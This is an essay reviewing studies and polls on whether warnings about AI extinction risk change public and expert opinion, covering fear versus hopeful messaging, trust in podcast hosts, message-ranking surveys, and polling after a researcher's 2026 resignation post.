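The experiments give little support to the claim, made by Karl Bode and other critics, that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but they also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely. Both results were probably noise. Neither appeared in the third and largest experiment, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered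 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, that many tests at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce three or four false positives. Extinction also never became people's main worry. Even those who had just read about it thought the immediate harms more likely.

This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but Bode also complained about the press and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention. A legislator with one hour a month for AI could spend all of it on superintelligence even if no voter had stopped caring about deepfakes.

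Five headlines are also a poor substitute for a 40-minute video. In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised test of a full video or episode by any of the creators discussed so far.

### Fear works better with a remedy

Drew Spartz and Jeffrey Ladish both think fear gets people's attention. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, tested fear's other effects by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One was frightening, one was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

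The frightening article raised people's estimates of extinction risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

But it had no such advantage in raising support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, and the hopeful one did slightly better than the others, though chance could explain the difference. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, but so were readers who thought regulation would work. The hopeful article convinced more people that regulation would work, and they also found the article more credible.

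Johanna warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have caused the difference. Still, the result agrees with a large body of research on frightening messages, mostly about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies covering more than 27,000 people and found that such messages usually had a modest effect in the intended direction. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something about the danger.

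ControlAI's videos follow this advice by sending viewers to a form that takes a few minutes. But quitting smoking removes much of the danger to the smoker, while emailing an MP only asks someone else to act. To get the benefit Johanna found, a creator would have to persuade viewers that the form is easy to fill in and that the proposed law could work, and a story that ends with everyone dead doesn't persuade them of either.

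### Do people believe a host more than a stranger?

Podnews' *Podcast hosts are your friends* (2026) reported a survey in which fans trusted the creators they listen to at least as much as their own friends, and 71% trusted their favourite creator more than social media influencers. The survey was commissioned by Wondery, a podcast company with an obvious interest in the result. It also asked fans about their favourites, whereas the Reuters Institute's respondents judged creators in general and found them less trustworthy than traditional media. Both results can be true, because people may distrust podcasters as a group but trust the one they've listened to for years.

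People can also trust a host without believing what the host says about extinction, though the Observatory's data hint that the two go together. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups, and the more trusted outlets converted more people. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video covered the White House's response to worries about AI, while CNN had a leading researcher explaining why he was worried. To isolate the effect of trust, an experiment would need to have a favourite host and a stranger deliver the same script.

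If hosts do have this advantage, it would apply to any message, including one the host doubts. Hank Green doubted the warning in his sponsored episode, but his viewers may still have found it more convincing because it came from him.

### What AI experts made of Aschenbrenner

Most of these studies tested members of the public, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. The study randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a warning by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, or, as a baseline, an ordinary magazine article about AI. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

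Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that one vivid essay immediately converts sceptical experts. One participant complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", a common objection to Aschenbrenner. Russell's more conventional piece was the best received.

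Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Robert Miles has spent years explaining this idea, among others. Experts who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Learning the theory may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn it.

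Experts' answers about AI risk depend heavily on how the question is phrased. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But when another team asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them, existential risk wasn't among the top ten answers, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* These results are compatible, because an expert can agree that a risk deserves concern and still spend very little time worrying about it.

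### Jobs and children come first

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, in research by the Seismic Foundation, people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety.

Seismic has also tested which messages people find most compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed them to 1,063 Americans, four at a time, and asked which was most and which was least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score the answers is:

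Score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Jobs ranked first overall, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important. But it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a message can come last and still persuade. The ranking also depends on the wording. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and three weak sentences about extinction could have lowered that theme's ranking too.

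Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than wording, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they've experienced. They recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. In their own focus groups, however, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

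The advice might win votes for AI regulation without persuading anyone that AI could kill them. That may be enough for a campaigner, but then we can't use support for regulation to judge whether people have accepted the argument about extinction.

### What changed after Jacob Coxon resigned

Ten months after Trippenbach and colleagues described how little attention extinction warnings got, one such warning on X got more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the post, published on 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had no YouTube channel or podcast.

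Coxon's warning got 100 million views, though little of it was new. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar complaint, got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. The warning itself can't explain a hundredfold difference in reach between similar warnings. Lichtenberg suggests that by September many Americans were already angry with AI companies about data centres and electricity bills. Senior Anthropic researchers also backed Coxon publicly. There may also have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him any more likely to be right than Sharma.

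The view counts also don't show that anyone agreed with Coxon, and some of the views came from people who thought he was being ridiculous. Lichtenberg cites "over 100 million accounts" as a sign that the subject has become respectable, but X counts a view when it displays a post, so one person can generate several.

Polls are a better guide to belief, and several came out in the following weeks, but their questions differed from those in earlier polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) provides a useful baseline from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* provides another from shortly before Coxon's post. The later figures come from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial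 Intelligence* (2026).

| Published | What people said | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| By late August 2026 | Named AI, without prompting, among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 34% |
| 16 September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| 30 September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

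The table's 53% and 73% aren't comparable enough to show a rise, because "concerned about a potential threat" is much easier to agree with than "likely to destroy humanity". Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second. The Observatory's 34% is lower because the survey didn't suggest AI to respondents.

The Observatory's series is more useful for tracking change because the Observatory has asked the same open question since 2022. The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey. That survey had about 300 respondents and a margin of error of around five points, and the Observatory says the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own. But the rise since 2022 is far too large to be chance, so public awareness was growing quickly before Coxon wrote anything. The Observatory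 suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems misbehaving were responsible.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. National totals don't show this difference. If alarming videos and news had persuaded everyone they reached, concern should have risen in both groups. Perhaps liberals now associate AI with the Trump administration and its allies in the industry. Conservatives may also listen to different people, including the hosts of All-In.

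It isn't clear that Coxon changed what the public believes. He may have changed what politicians were willing to say, since within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". People's priorities seem to have stayed much the same. Quinnipiac found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were concerned about jobs. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said in October that AI was developing too fast.

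Belief doesn't always affect behaviour, either. In the October 2025 survey, most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles gives the hypothetical example of someone who reads that a senior AI safety researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, then asks a chatbot to draft an email within the hour.

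### From a persuaded viewer to public opinion

Even a perfect experiment on a video wouldn't show that the channel behind it had moved public opinion. That also depends on how many people the channel reaches:

Change in public opinion = share of the public reached × share persuaded × share still persuaded later

Even if each of the 8.9 million views of 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video came from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 3.3% of adults. If the Observatory's 22% were right and applied to all of those viewers, the video would have moved national opinion by 0.7 percentage points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so the video could work as its makers hoped without causing a shift that such a poll could reliably detect.

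By the same calculation, a channel with a 22% conversion rate would have had to reach about 45% of American adults, or 120 million people, who hadn't already thought of AI as a cause of extinction to produce the 10-point rise in awareness between December 2025 and August 2026. No single channel discussed here reaches nearly that many. Together they might have contributed to the rise, but newspapers and television were covering the same events, and the polls can't separate the channels' effects from those of other media.

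Experiments also remove the viewer's choice. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read the headlines they were assigned, while people who click on a Species video have already shown some interest. Those viewers may be easier to persuade than average, or they may already agree with the video, so watching it wouldn't change their views.

A better test would follow people for months as they watch particular creators. Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues did this for politics during the 2024 US election. They encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December, choosing at random which kind each person followed, and paid some of them for passing quizzes on the content. The people offered paid quizzes adopted more liberal policy positions. Creators who mostly talked about other things earned more trust from viewers and had more influence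 per political video than creators who talked about politics all the time.

If that holds for AI, an occasional warning from someone like Hank Green could persuade more people per view than a video from a channel devoted to the subject. But the clearest effects were among people who had a financial reason to keep watching, which ordinary subscribers don't have. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with creators who cover AI risk.
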